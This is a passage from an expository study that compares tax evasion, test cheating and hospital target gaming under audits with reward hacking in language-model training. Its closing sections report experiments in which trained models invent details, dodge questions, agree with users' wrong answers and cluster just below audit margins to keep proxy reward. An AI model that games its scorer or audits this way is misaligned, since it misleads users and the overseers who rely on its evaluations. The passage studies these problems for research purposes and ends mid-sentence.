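$$EU = (1-p)\,u(\pi-\tau\hat\pi) + p\,u\big(\pi-\tau\pi-\theta\tau(\pi-\hat\pi)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the tax rate and $\theta$ the fine per dollar of evaded tax. The new element is the probability of detection and punishment:

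$$p = p\!\left(\frac{\hat\pi+\varepsilon}{\hat R}\right)$$

The chance of an audit falls as the reported profit rate rises. A profit of $100 is more believable on sales of $1,000 than on sales of $1 million. Ecuadorian tax officials told the researchers that they look at this rate when they choose whom to audit. The tiny number $\varepsilon$ only ensures that a firm reporting no profit looks more suspicious the more it sells.

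If the authority knows nothing else about the firm, the firm can lower its taxable profit by hiding revenue or by inventing costs, but hiding revenue gives it a higher reported profit rate. So it hides revenue, and in the model it does not claim even its genuine costs. If the authority then learns that revenue is at least $R_T$, the probability of punishment jumps to its maximum for any firm that reports less, so a firm that amends its return reports exactly $R_T$. It then decides how many costs to add. Each extra dollar of costs saves tax but lowers the profit rate and makes an audit more likely. In the sample return, the added costs leave the profit rate at 4.9 percent, close to the 5.2 percent that had seemed safe before.

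An earlier draft, *Tax Me if You Can* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2014), proves that in the extreme case where audits and penalties depend only on reported profit, third-party reports of revenue bring in no extra tax. A firm can add a dollar of costs for each dollar of revenue the reports reveal, and so report the same profit as before. Reports from suppliers don't prevent this, because they set a minimum for a firm's costs but no maximum. The firm may have made genuine purchases that no supplier reported.

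Hidden revenue and false costs are therefore close to perfect substitutes, since a dollar of either lowers taxable profit by a dollar.

### Shifts to other items, methods and countries

American small businesses responded to a similar check in much the same way. In 2011, the IRS began to receive Form 1099-K, on which payment companies report a business's card sales. In *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?*, Slemrod, Collins and colleagues (2017) found a fairly small effect on sole proprietors as a whole. They then focused on those who declared receipts equal to or slightly above the amount on the form, because the form was most likely to have influenced this group. In this group, 30 percent filed a return with business income for the first time. The working paper found that the form raised filers' declared receipts by up to 24 percent, but that they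 largely offset the increase by declaring higher expenses, which no third party reports. The researchers selected this group because its members seemed to respond to the form, so these results are weak evidence about the typical small business.

Importers in the Philippines switched to a different method of avoiding duty when customs inspections expanded, as Dean Yang found in *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008). Inspectors checked goods before shipment only above a minimum value, so importers could avoid duty by keeping shipments small. The government then lowered the minimum for goods from some countries, and Yang used goods from the other countries as a control group. Importers made less use of small shipments to avoid duty on goods from the affected countries, but they brought more of those goods in through export processing zones, where they owed no duty. Yang could not rule out that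 total avoidance stayed the same.

The shift was larger for products with high tariffs and large import volumes. This fits the one-off switching cost in the earlier worked example, because an importer will set up a new route only if it saves enough duty.

Bank deposits are easy to move between countries. During the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the G20 countries pressed tax havens to sign treaties to share bank information with other governments. Each treaty covered only two countries, so a French saver with a Swiss account might lose secrecy there but keep it by moving the money to a haven that had no treaty with France. In *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman tracked deposits by the owner's home country and the bank's location. Their results suggest that tax evaders mostly moved deposits to havens without a treaty rather than bringing them home. The data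 are totals for pairs of countries, so they cannot show which depositors moved their money or which of them owed tax.

Governments later closed many of these gaps with the Common Reporting Standard, under which banks in participating countries automatically report foreigners' accounts every year. The standard covers financial accounts but not real estate. Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry found that residents of participating countries bought more British real estate through companies in tax havens after governments announced the standard. They estimate that roughly a quarter of the money that left the havens in response went into real estate. For real estate alone, the displacement ratio would be about 0.25. Some of the other three quarters may have gone into assets that nobody has counted.

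### Bunching below a threshold

Economists measure bunching below a size threshold for stricter monitoring by plotting the number of firms at each level of revenue. They fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, then compare the actual number of firms near the threshold with the number expected from the curve.

Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms in each €100,000 band of revenue around a threshold of €6 million, but 150 firms report revenue in the band just below it and the bands above are 50 firms short in total. At 100 firms per band, those 50 extra firms would normally be spread over at least €50,000 above the threshold, so some of them must have cut their reported revenue by about that much.

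Spain's Large Taxpayers Unit monitors firms above a six-million-euro threshold more strictly. In *Under the Radar* (2018), Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found that Spanish firms cluster just below this threshold. The clustering was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. Stricter inspection matters more to a firm whose customers keep invoices than to one that sells for cash, because inspectors can compare the firm's books with its customers' records.

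Bunching is good evidence that firms want to avoid monitoring, but on its own it does not show how they avoid it. A firm can stay below €6 million by hiding sales or by turning customers away, and only hiding sales is a violation. The method also does not measure evasion by firms far below the threshold, which do not need to adjust their figures to stay under it.

In Ecuador, bunching appeared after notices told firms the revenue figure that third parties had reported. Before the notices, only 3.8 percent of returns matched that figure exactly, which is consistent with the tax authority having hardly used it. Among firms that amended their returns after learning the figure, 39 percent matched it for 2009 and 35 percent for 2010, compared with 6 percent for 2008, a year for which the notices omitted it. Taxpayers can bunch at a figure only if they know it, so a lack of bunching does not prove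 that they are honest. The fixed audit margin that Wang and colleagues used in AI training created a similar point where a model could bunch.

### Cases where more reporting reduced evasion

Displacement is not inevitable. In the second year of the Danish experiment, the tax authority sent randomly selected taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income. Evasion on third-party-reported income was already near zero, and a false figure there would have contradicted the employer's or bank's report, so taxpayers could not easily shift their evasion to it.

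The Brazilian state of São Paulo extended checks to sales that nobody outside the shop normally verifies. It rewarded shoppers who asked for receipts and let them see online whether the shop had reported the sale. In *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019), Joana Naritomi found that the programme raised shops' reported sales by at least 21 percent over four years. Firms also reported higher expenses, as in Ecuador, but this displacement offset only part of the gain, and tax revenue still rose by 9.3 percent after the cost of the rewards.

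In Kenya, when one VAT-registered firm sells to another, the seller owes tax on the sale and the buyer deducts the same amount. Both report it, so the two figures should agree. If the seller reports 100 shillings of tax and the buyer claims 160, the government may lose 60. *Revenue consequences of VAT misreporting in Kenya* (Otindo, Muguchu and Sørensen, 2026) compared 63.4 million monthly totals for pairs of firms from 2016 to 2023. The combined shortfall fell from more than 10 billion shillings a month in early 2016 to slightly below zero at the end of 2023.

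A single mismatch is not enough to tell which firm is wrong, so the researchers estimated how far each firm's reports tended to differ from those of all its trading partners. They used these estimates to assign the discrepancies and recalculate every firm's tax bill. In 2016, firms reported about half of the VAT they would have owed without misreporting, and by the end of 2023 they reported more than 80 percent.

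During these years, Kenya introduced several systems for checking VAT. A 2018 system automatically rejected deductions that did not match a seller's report. The tax authority withdrew it after a few months, partly because it had rejected claims over small rounding errors. Electronic invoicing followed in 2021 and expanded in 2023. The study is descriptive and does not attribute its findings to any particular reform.

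The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Some sellers had declared the tax on their sales to other firms but lumped those sales together with sales to unregistered customers, so the buyers' claims had no matching record. If these sellers began to list their customers properly, the measured shortfall would shrink without any extra tax being collected. Otindo and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their estimate of lost revenue as an upper bound.

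Kenya's overall VAT revenue also gives reason to doubt that total evasion fell much. It has stayed around 4 percent of national income, and the share of potential revenue that the country collects from consumption has declined. A large fall in evasion should have raised both unless something offset it, such as exemptions, reduced rates, or more evasion on sales to consumers, which only the seller reports. Otindo and colleagues expect firms to shift evasion to consumer sales and imports as other checks improve, but do not measure this. Their strong evidence that misreporting between firms fell is therefore only weak evidence that evasion fell overall.

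### What makes an offset harder

Whether an unverified item can cancel a verified one matters more than the share of income that third parties report. A Danish employee with 95 percent of her income verified could still wipe out her tax bill if she could claim an invented business loss of any size. *Tax Me if You Can* makes this point with a model in which third-party reporting becomes useful only once the authority stops taxpayers from reporting unlimited losses.

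For the same reason, it matters whether a report sets a minimum or a maximum. In Ecuador, a firm could add costs without naming a supplier who might contradict it. When a VAT authority accepts a deduction only if a seller has reported the same sale, an invented purchase fails the check. Kenya's 2018 system worked this way, but it also denied deductions to honest buyers when sellers made mistakes.

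Governments can also remove the unverified item from the calculation. Carrillo and colleagues suggest limiting deductions to costs that are easy to verify. They also cite research on Pakistan in which a tax on revenue can be preferable to a tax on profit where firms can easily inflate their costs. In the sample return, a 1 percent tax on revenue would raise $648 from the correction, compared with $551 under the profit tax, and false costs would not reduce it. But a revenue tax distorts production and takes money from firms that make no profit.

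None of these rules helps if taxpayers can ignore the result, as most of the notified firms in Ecuador did. Third-party reports and ordinary audits work best together, because tax authorities can use the reports to check the verifiable items cheaply and leave auditors free to examine the others.

### Evasion that leaves no record

A matched invoice can still be false if the firm that issued it is dishonest. Carrillo, Pomeranz, Singhal and Dave Donaldson later studied "ghost firms" in Ecuador, which exist to sell false receipts to real firms. In *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (2023), they found that about 5 percent of firms used such receipts in a year. Tax authorities can't detect the fraud by comparing the buyer's and seller's returns, because both report the same transaction.

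Auditors also miss some evasion, and statisticians have to estimate how much. The IRS adjusts its audit results for undetected income, but it warns that its projections do not fully cover corporations, foreign and illegal activities, or digital assets. The US Government Accountability Office tried to include more of the hidden evasion. Its report *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts annual losses from fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion, based partly on simulations of undetected fraud and of evasion in the shadow economy. With a range this wide, a great deal of displacement could go unnoticed.

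Taxpayers can also prevent a third-party report from being created. The Ecuadorian notices concerned past years, for which the reports already existed. In later years, a firm that had learned how the authority found its sales could ask customers to pay in cash. Its declared revenue would then match the third-party figure, and a researcher comparing the two would conclude that the firm had started to comply.

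## Performance targets in schools, hospitals and environmental regulation

A shop can keep a sale out of the tax authority's records by asking for cash. Schools and hospitals often have more control over what the authorities see, because their own staff collect the answer sheets and record the waiting times. Governments set targets for test scores and waiting times, and managers who miss them may lose their jobs. No set of targets covers everything a school or hospital does, so staff can also meet them by doing less of the work the targets leave out.

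### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Campbell's law, from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The indicator also becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Police work provided an example of each half. Some American cities judged their police by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise that share by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, which corrupts the number. They could also raise it by rewarding a burglar caught in the act for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. This corrupts the justice system itself, because a burglar who confessed to more crimes could get a lighter sentence. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell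 cites, believed many of these confessions were false.

Campbell's law is that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote counts, although elections had far more safeguards against fraud. Campbell thought this was because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while politicians had hardly used the census. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

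The economist Charles Goodhart proposed Goodhart's law in the mid-1970s, when he was writing about British measures of the money supply. According to Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, the law is that a statistical regularity starts to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later phrased it more memorably: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

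Goodhart's law concerns only whether a measure remains informative once it becomes a target, whereas Campbell's law also predicts damage to the activity being measured. Suppose children from homes with many books read better, and a government starts to reward schools for the number of books in pupils' homes. The schools post free books to every family. The number of books no longer predicts reading ability, as Goodhart's law would suggest, but nobody reads worse. Wang and Huang's conjectured "Campbell regime" for AI is narrower than Campbell's law because it covers only systems that work to make their outputs harder to judge.

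### Improvement, neglect and falsification

Suppose an eye clinic gives 60 appointments a week to new patients and 40 to returning ones, and a target limits only how long new patients wait. Ten new patients are about to exceed the limit. The clinic can produce the same reported result in three ways. It can add ten appointments, which is a real improvement. It can give ten returning patients' appointments to the new patients, which neglects unmeasured work. Or it can change ten dates in its records, which is falsification.

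Only neglect counts as displacement, because falsifying the record hides late appointments without moving the harm elsewhere. If a missed follow-up is as bad as a late first appointment, the clinic's displacement ratio is 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect when the two kinds of work compete for the same effort.

Much of what people call gaming lies between neglect and falsification. Hood and Piotrowska compare it to tax avoidance, which exploits loopholes, rather than tax evasion, which involves lying. Their example is a Soviet cartoon about a factory that had to produce a certain weight of nails and met the target with one enormous nail. The nail was real and broke no rules, but nobody could use it.

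### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In 1996, Chicago's public schools began to attach consequences to scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. If fewer than 15 percent of a school's pupils reached the national norm in reading, the school went on probation, and its staff could eventually lose their posts. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics to move up a grade.

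Some teachers responded by changing their pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of the city's elementary classrooms each year. They had every pupil's answer to every question but not the answer sheets, so they could not look for erasures and looked for two other signs instead.

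One was a jump in scores that did not last. If a teacher inflates a class's scores, the pupils know no more than before, and their progress should look unusually poor the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked all classes by their average gain and calculated

$$\text{SCORE} = g_t^2 + (1-g_{t+1})^2$$

where $g_t$ is the class's percentile rank this year, written as a fraction, and $g_{t+1}$ is the same pupils' rank next year. A class at the 50th percentile in both years scores 0.5. One that goes from the 97th percentile to the 5th scores 1.84.

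The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, so the researchers searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to arise by chance. They also checked how closely pupils' answers agreed across the whole test, whether the agreement was concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

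Honest classes sometimes show one of these signs but should rarely show both. If the signs were unrelated, only 0.25 percent of classes (5 percent of 5 percent) would be in the top 5 percent on both, but in Chicago more than 1 percent were. Jacob and Levitt used the less suspicious classes to estimate how many would have shown both signs by chance, and attributed the excess to cheating.

The method misses a lot of cheating. When the researchers simulated cheating by correcting three answers in their data for a quarter of a class, it detected only 4 percent of cases. Even when they changed six answers for half the class, it detected fewer than 60 percent. But it produced few false positives, flagging only 2 percent of cases when they simulated gains of the same size from good teaching.

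In 2002, the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their suspicions. A few weeks after the regular exam, more than 100 classes took another version under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. The table gives average gains since the previous spring, in points on the exam's scale. The typical Chicago class gained 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in mathematics on the regular exam.

| Classes retested | Reading, regular exam | Reading, retest | Maths, regular exam | Maths, retest |
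|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Classes with both signs lost most of their unusual gains, while classes with large gains and normal answers kept theirs. The second row probably shows weak teachers who had cheated to look average. Their pupils had actually learned about half as much as others in the city. This was an unusually direct test of a method for detecting wrongdoing.

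The cheating also followed the incentives, as Becker's theory would predict. It increased after 1996 in low-achieving classes, which were at risk, but not in average or better ones. In a class one standard deviation below the mean, each of the two policies raised the rate of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of about 1 percent. Classes that combined two grades were 65 percent less likely to cheat, presumably because the teacher would have to alter two different tests. Cheating was also rarer in classes where more pupils' scores were excluded from the official results.

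### What pupils learned

Cheating explains very little of the rise in Chicago's scores. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob 2002, a working paper published in a journal in 2005) compared the city with other large midwestern districts and estimated that the policy raised mathematics scores by about 0.35 standard deviations and reading scores by about 0.25. The mathematics gain would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

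Most of these pupils did answer more questions correctly. But they also took a state exam that did not count towards promotion or probation, and Chicago's scores on that exam mostly continued along their earlier trend. If the policy had made pupils better at mathematics in general, scores should have risen above trend on both exams.

Jacob looked at individual questions to find out what had improved. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematics, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on estimation, interpreting data and solving problems. Basic skills made up more of the Iowa exam than of the state exam, so teachers had apparently fitted their lessons to the Iowa exam. In reading, gains depended much more on a question's position than on its type. The share of correct answers rose by 6.7 points in the last fifth of the exam and by 3.6 points in the first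 fifth, which suggests that pupils were trying harder for longer.

Pupils had no new reason to persevere on the state exam, so part of the gap between the exams may reflect how hard they tried on the day rather than narrower learning.

Jacob's comparison of Chicago pupils before and after the policy provides limited evidence that teachers neglected other subjects. Scores in science and social studies, which had no consequences attached, rose, though gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large. Teachers probably moved time towards mathematics and reading, and low-achieving pupils gained least in science and social studies. But the comparison does not show how fast scores in those two subjects would have risen without the policy.

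*Building on the Basics* (Winters, Greene and Trivitt, 2008) found that pupils at Florida schools threatened with sanctions made gains in science, although science did not count towards the school's grade. This positive side effect is a diffusion of benefits. A child who reads better can also learn more from a science book, which makes reading and science complements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms.

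Schools can also raise their results by changing which pupils count. The share of Chicago pupils in special education rose from 11.6 to 13.9 percent, and many pupils in special education were exempt from the exam or had scores that did not count. Some of them may have needed the help. More pupils also repeated grades that the promotion rule did not cover, which gave them an extra year before they reached a grade that it did cover.

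If a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, the rating improves when a pupil moves from just below the pass mark to just above it, but not when one moves from the 5th percentile to the 15th, even though the second pupil may have learned more. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago's school reform and the federal No Child Left Behind law of 2002. After both, scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for those at the bottom. The required standard varied between the programmes, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils close to whichever standard applied.

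An earlier version of *Rotten Apples* found that cheating teachers were most likely to alter answers for children between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally. The 50th percentile was the level that counted for school probation.

### "Targets and terror" in English hospitals

In 2001, the British government began publishing annual star ratings for England's public health-care organisations. Each rating summed up about 50 kinds of target, a few of which carried the most weight. Managers of organisations that did badly could lose their jobs. Both critics and supporters came to call the system "targets and terror".

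*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) documents rapid improvement in reported results. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some managed only 40 percent, but by early 2003 the worst service reached nearly 70 percent.

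Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming from inspectors, auditors, doctors' surveys and a parliamentary inquiry:

| Target | What some organisations did |
|---|---|
| Ambulance arrives within 8 minutes | Changed recorded times that were slightly too long |
| Ambulance arrives within 8 minutes | Allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns |
| Patient spends under 4 hours in the emergency department | Kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, before the clock started |
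| Patient spends under 4 hours in the emergency department | Cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while the government was measuring |
| Emergency patient gets a bed within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds |
| New eye patient gets an appointment in time | Cancelled or delayed follow-up appointments |

When ambulance response times are recorded accurately, the number of calls falls unevenly as the times get longer. In some services, the number jumped at eight minutes, presumably because staff had shortened the recorded times of calls that took between eight and nine minutes. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services.

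The eye appointments are the clearest case of displacement. A large hospital met its target for new patients by neglecting follow-up appointments for returning patients, which no target covered. Staff traced the loss of sight in 25 patients over two years to missed follow-ups, and the true number was probably higher.

Patient surveys give some idea of how much the official emergency figures overstated performance. Officially, 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours in the department in 2004/05, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients reported this, up from 69 percent two years earlier. Patients may misremember times, but they had no target to meet, and their answers suggest a real improvement that was smaller than the official one.

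Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported success was genuine, because the government had not systematically audited the figures. Hospitals' star ratings were unrelated to the clinical quality of their adult intensive care.

### England compared with Wales and Scotland

Comparing England with the rest of the United Kingdom is a better test of the effect of targets than looking at England alone. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland had similar health services and also raised health spending, but they did not publish star ratings or punish managers for missing targets. *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a 2014 summary by the London School of Economics (LSE), reports that by 2002 waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales. In March 2003, English hospitals reported almost no patients waiting more than 12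 months for a planned admission, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

Falsified records could explain part of the difference, since English managers had more reason to lie. National auditors had found that nine English hospital organisations wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records. England's list held about a million people at the time, so that many adjustments would account for less than one percentage point. The auditors did not check every hospital, but a 16-point gap would require many times more tampering than they found.

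Scotland later held its hospitals more strictly to account for their targets, and its waiting times came to match England's. That makes it less likely that England's shorter waits were due to some other difference between the two countries. LSE is summarising research by its own professor, Gwyn Bevan, who helped develop the star ratings and so might be expected to favour them, but he also co-wrote the catalogue of gaming.

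Hospitals could still have shortened waits by giving less attention to other care. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Carol Propper and colleagues, 2010) tested for this by comparing parts of the United Kingdom and following individual English hospitals. It found that the targets reduced waiting times, and it found no sign that hospitals had diverted activity from less closely monitored care or that patients were in worse health on discharge. In the team's 2008 comparison with Scotland, the size of the benefit depended on whether they used published or unpublished Scottish figures, but England did better on both.

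This is reassuring about hospital patients on average, but it does not contradict the evidence from the eye clinic. Measures of health at discharge do not include people who miss an outpatient appointment, because they were not admitted. Even if researchers had measured eyesight, 25 cases of blindness at one hospital would barely change a national average.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, 2018) found that the four-hour emergency target distorted doctors' decisions but greatly benefited patients. The researchers used the bunching of patients just before four hours to estimate what would have happened without the target. It shortened the affected patients' stay by about 19 minutes. It also led doctors to admit more patients to hospital wards, which ends the measured wait and costs money. Deaths among the affected patients fell by 14 percent, which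 the researchers attribute mainly to faster treatment rather than to the extra admissions. A spike just before a deadline is therefore not enough to show that a target is doing harm.

### Air pollution when nobody is measuring

Under the American Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations measure particle pollution only once every six days, on dates the government publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite images to estimate daily pollution near these stations and found that the air was about 1.6 percent dirtier on days when the monitors were off.

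Weekly rhythms cannot explain this gap, because a six-day monitoring cycle covers every day of the week once over 42 days. The gap was larger when pollution was high and an area was in more danger of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

The gap alone does not show that pollution moved to other days. Suppose a town would normally emit 100 units a day. If its factories cut emissions to 98.4 units every sixth day and change nothing else, the other days stay at 100 and the displacement ratio is zero. If they postpone the work, the missing 1.6 units are spread over the next five days, which rise to 100.32 each, and the ratio is 1. The gaps in the two cases are 1.6 and 1.92 units, too close for a satellite study to tell apart without knowing the normal level. Zou interprets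 the pattern as short-lived suppression on monitored days, which is closer to the first case. If so, the schedule reduces pollution slightly, and the official average understates what remains by about 1.3 percent.

In China, local officials controlled the measurements, and the distortion was much larger. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone et al., 2022) studied the switch to automatic monitors, which happened on different days in different cities. Reported particle pollution immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. Installing a monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so if the new readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

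### How common gaming is

The case for targets is strongest for English waiting times. Long waits had persisted for 40 years before the star ratings, and researchers who looked for harm to other care mostly found none. LSE concludes that targets with sanctions can work if they accurately measure something important and staff cannot easily manipulate them. One of its examples is ambulance response times, but inspectors found evidence of manipulation in a third of ambulance services. It may be more accurate to say that a target can do good even when some people cheat, as long as most of the improvement is real.

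One objection is that losses occur mainly where nobody keeps records. Observational studies are good at showing that a measured number changed, and a comparison such as England with Wales can give strong evidence that the target caused the change. They can also find patterns that honest work would not produce, such as the spike in ambulance times. But, like the field experiments on policing and audits, they miss harm that nobody records. The hospital in the parliamentary inquiry knew which patients had gone blind because its staff had filled in an incident form for each one. Another hospital could have caused the same harm without recording it, leaving researchers no evidence.

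However, the best-known cases probably exaggerate how common gaming is. People retell them because they are shocking, and Campbell chose his examples to illustrate a problem, not to estimate its frequency. Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed at 7 to 33 percent in the studies they cite. The low end comes from spot checks in which auditors found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 hospital organisations. These percentages are shares of organisations rather than of results, so a hospital that altered a few records counts the same as one that altered thousands.

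Gaming may also become more common as a system ages. Bevan and Hood distinguish between staff who honestly try to meet their targets and staff who share the government's aims but will game the system given a reason and an opportunity. Honest managers who see others prosper by gaming may learn to do it too. If so, a study of the first few years would underestimate the eventual rate. Bevan and Hood suggest that governments keep some details of the measurement uncertain, audit the data and make random inspection visits, which is close to Lazear's argument for secret checks.

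Random checks would also show how common gaming is, as the Danish tax audits did for evasion. The Chicago retest included 24 classes chosen at random. Their average gains fell only from 14.5 points to 12.2, so most of the gain the city reported for them was real. But each class was retested in only one subject, and at the rates Jacob and Levitt estimated, the sample would probably have contained no more than one class that had cheated.

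## Training experiments that vary the audit, the fine or the patch

In 2026, several teams trained the same model more than once and varied the audits, the fines or the verifier. The results give good evidence on how well a check suppresses the violations it covers, but less evidence on displacement, because few teams counted the violations the check did not cover both with and without the check in place.

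### What two scoring models rewarded

Wang and colleagues used two scoring models that rewarded confident detail and the appearance of diligence. They call the score used in training the proxy reward. To estimate true quality, they used a gold reward, the average score from two larger scoring models that took no part in ordinary training. Both rewards are in standard deviations, so one can be subtracted from the other. Wang and colleagues call the difference "rent", after the economists' term for income that a firm gets from a regulator without producing anything of value.

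Proxy reward rose steadily over 600 training steps, while gold reward levelled off. The share of the gain that quality did not back up is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

where $\Delta z_p$ and $\Delta z_g$ are the gains in proxy and gold reward. If proxy reward rises by 2 and gold reward by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40 percent. In the four combinations of model and scorer that the team trained, it ended between 41 and 66 percent.

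What filled this share depended on the scorer. One scorer favoured confident detail. On answers from the starting models, it rated invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an honest admission of uncertainty, and models trained against it invented details in nearly every trial. The two models trained against the other scorer invented details in only 17 and 30 percent of trials, but they left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 percent.

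A developer who switched from the first scorer to the second would therefore see invention fall by 70 to 80 percentage points and unanswered questions rise by 57 to 88. This looks like displacement, but the comparison cannot show that a check on invention caused the evasion, because a new scorer changes the reward for every behavior at once.

The models also agreed with wrong answers that users had suggested. Gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for these responses than for others, but both scorers rated them about the same. During training, the effect of a wrong suggestion on the models' answers stayed within nine percentage points of its starting level in every combination. The covariance rule predicts this for a trait unrelated to the reward, so a violation that goes unchecked throughout training does not necessarily grow.

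### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

Wang and colleagues then added audits to one combination, in which the model and the scorer both came from the Qwen family. With probability $p$, an audit replaced a response's proxy reward with

$$R = z_g - F\,\max(0,\; z_p - z_g - \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance and $F$ sets the size of the fine. They kept $p \times F$ at 1, so that the expected fine stayed the same as audits became more frequent. Becker's model predicts equal deterrence in that case for risk-neutral offenders. Two language models from another family then compared the final responses with those of the starting model.

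| Training | Responses audited | F | Preferred to starting model | Unbacked share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Intermediate audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Gold reward without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Gold reward for every response | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

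The last figure is negative because gold reward rose more than proxy reward. With the expected fine held constant, auditing ten times as often raised the preference rate by 3.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Nearly all of that increase came as the audit rate rose from 2 to 5 percent. The rare audits with large fines halved the unbacked share but hardly improved the responses.

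Becker argued that criminals respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity because they have a taste for risk. In training, a simpler explanation is that rare large fines make the updates noisy. Suppose that eight responses to a task all have a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 1, that the tolerance is 0.5, and that an audit picks one of them. Its reward drops to −24 if $F$ is 50 and to −1.5 if $F$ is 5. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the other seven. With the severe fine, the audited response gets an advantage of −26 and each of the others gets +3.7, although they are equally bad. With the mild fine, the advantages are −3.5 and +0.5. These errors average out over many audits, but there are only a tenth as many audits when the fine is severe. In the real runs, the most extreme advantage was −28.7 with 2 percent audits, −7.5 with 20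 percent and −1.3 with none.

Unlike Wang and colleagues' algorithm, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the same example, the audited response would get −2.65 and the others +0.38 at either fine. Raising the fine would add no deterrence, so audit frequency might matter even more in GRPO than in these runs.

Another explanation for the result, harder to exclude, is that more audits also put more gold reward into training, which improves the model even without fines. Wang and colleagues tested this at an audit rate of 5 percent, where gold reward alone added 1.4 points and the fine added a further 2.9. They concluded that deterrence accounted for most of the improvement, but they did not run the same test at 20 percent. Without fines, the preference rate was 68.0 percent when they audited 5 percent of responses and 75.7 percent when they audited all of them.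 A run at 20 percent without fines would probably fall between those two figures, as the run with fines did at 71.4 percent.

### Random and targeted audits

Targeted audits checked responses that the main scorer rated higher than a second scorer did, by more than a fixed margin. They produced a preference rate of 73.1 percent, the best of any partial audit, but the audit rate rose from the intended 5 percent to 8.2 percent because the two scorers disagreed more as training went on. The preference rate gained 0.26 points per thousand audits with targeting and 0.28 with random audits of 5 percent of responses. With random audits of 20 percent, the gain was only about 0.08 points per thousand, so the benefit of extra audits shrank quickly.

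Wang and colleagues also looked for bunching just below the margin, using the method economists use on tax data, and found 3.7 percent more responses there than expected. With random audits, which have no margin to avoid, the excess was 0.1 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, so chance could explain the difference. If the bunching is real, training could have produced it without the model knowing about the margin, because training favours responses that keep their full reward.

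These experiments measured incomplete suppression, not displacement. The team put its questions about nonexistent studies and laws only to models trained without audits, so it is unknown whether the audits reduced fabrication, or whether the audited models shifted to faults that the gold scorers also miss.

A penalty on long responses came closer to testing displacement. It cut the average length from 424 to 152 tokens (short pieces of text), but the unbacked share of the gain rose from 41 to 60 percent and the preference rate fell to 60.4 percent. The model may have compensated by pleasing the scorer in other ways, but the shorter answers may also have left out useful content. The team did not report which behaviours changed.

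### Rules patched after every exploit

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested outright bans in place of fines. They built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations, such as those on drug patents and credit cards, and removed the amendments that had later closed loopholes. They invented the other 40 and planted loopholes in them. Each round of training went as follows:

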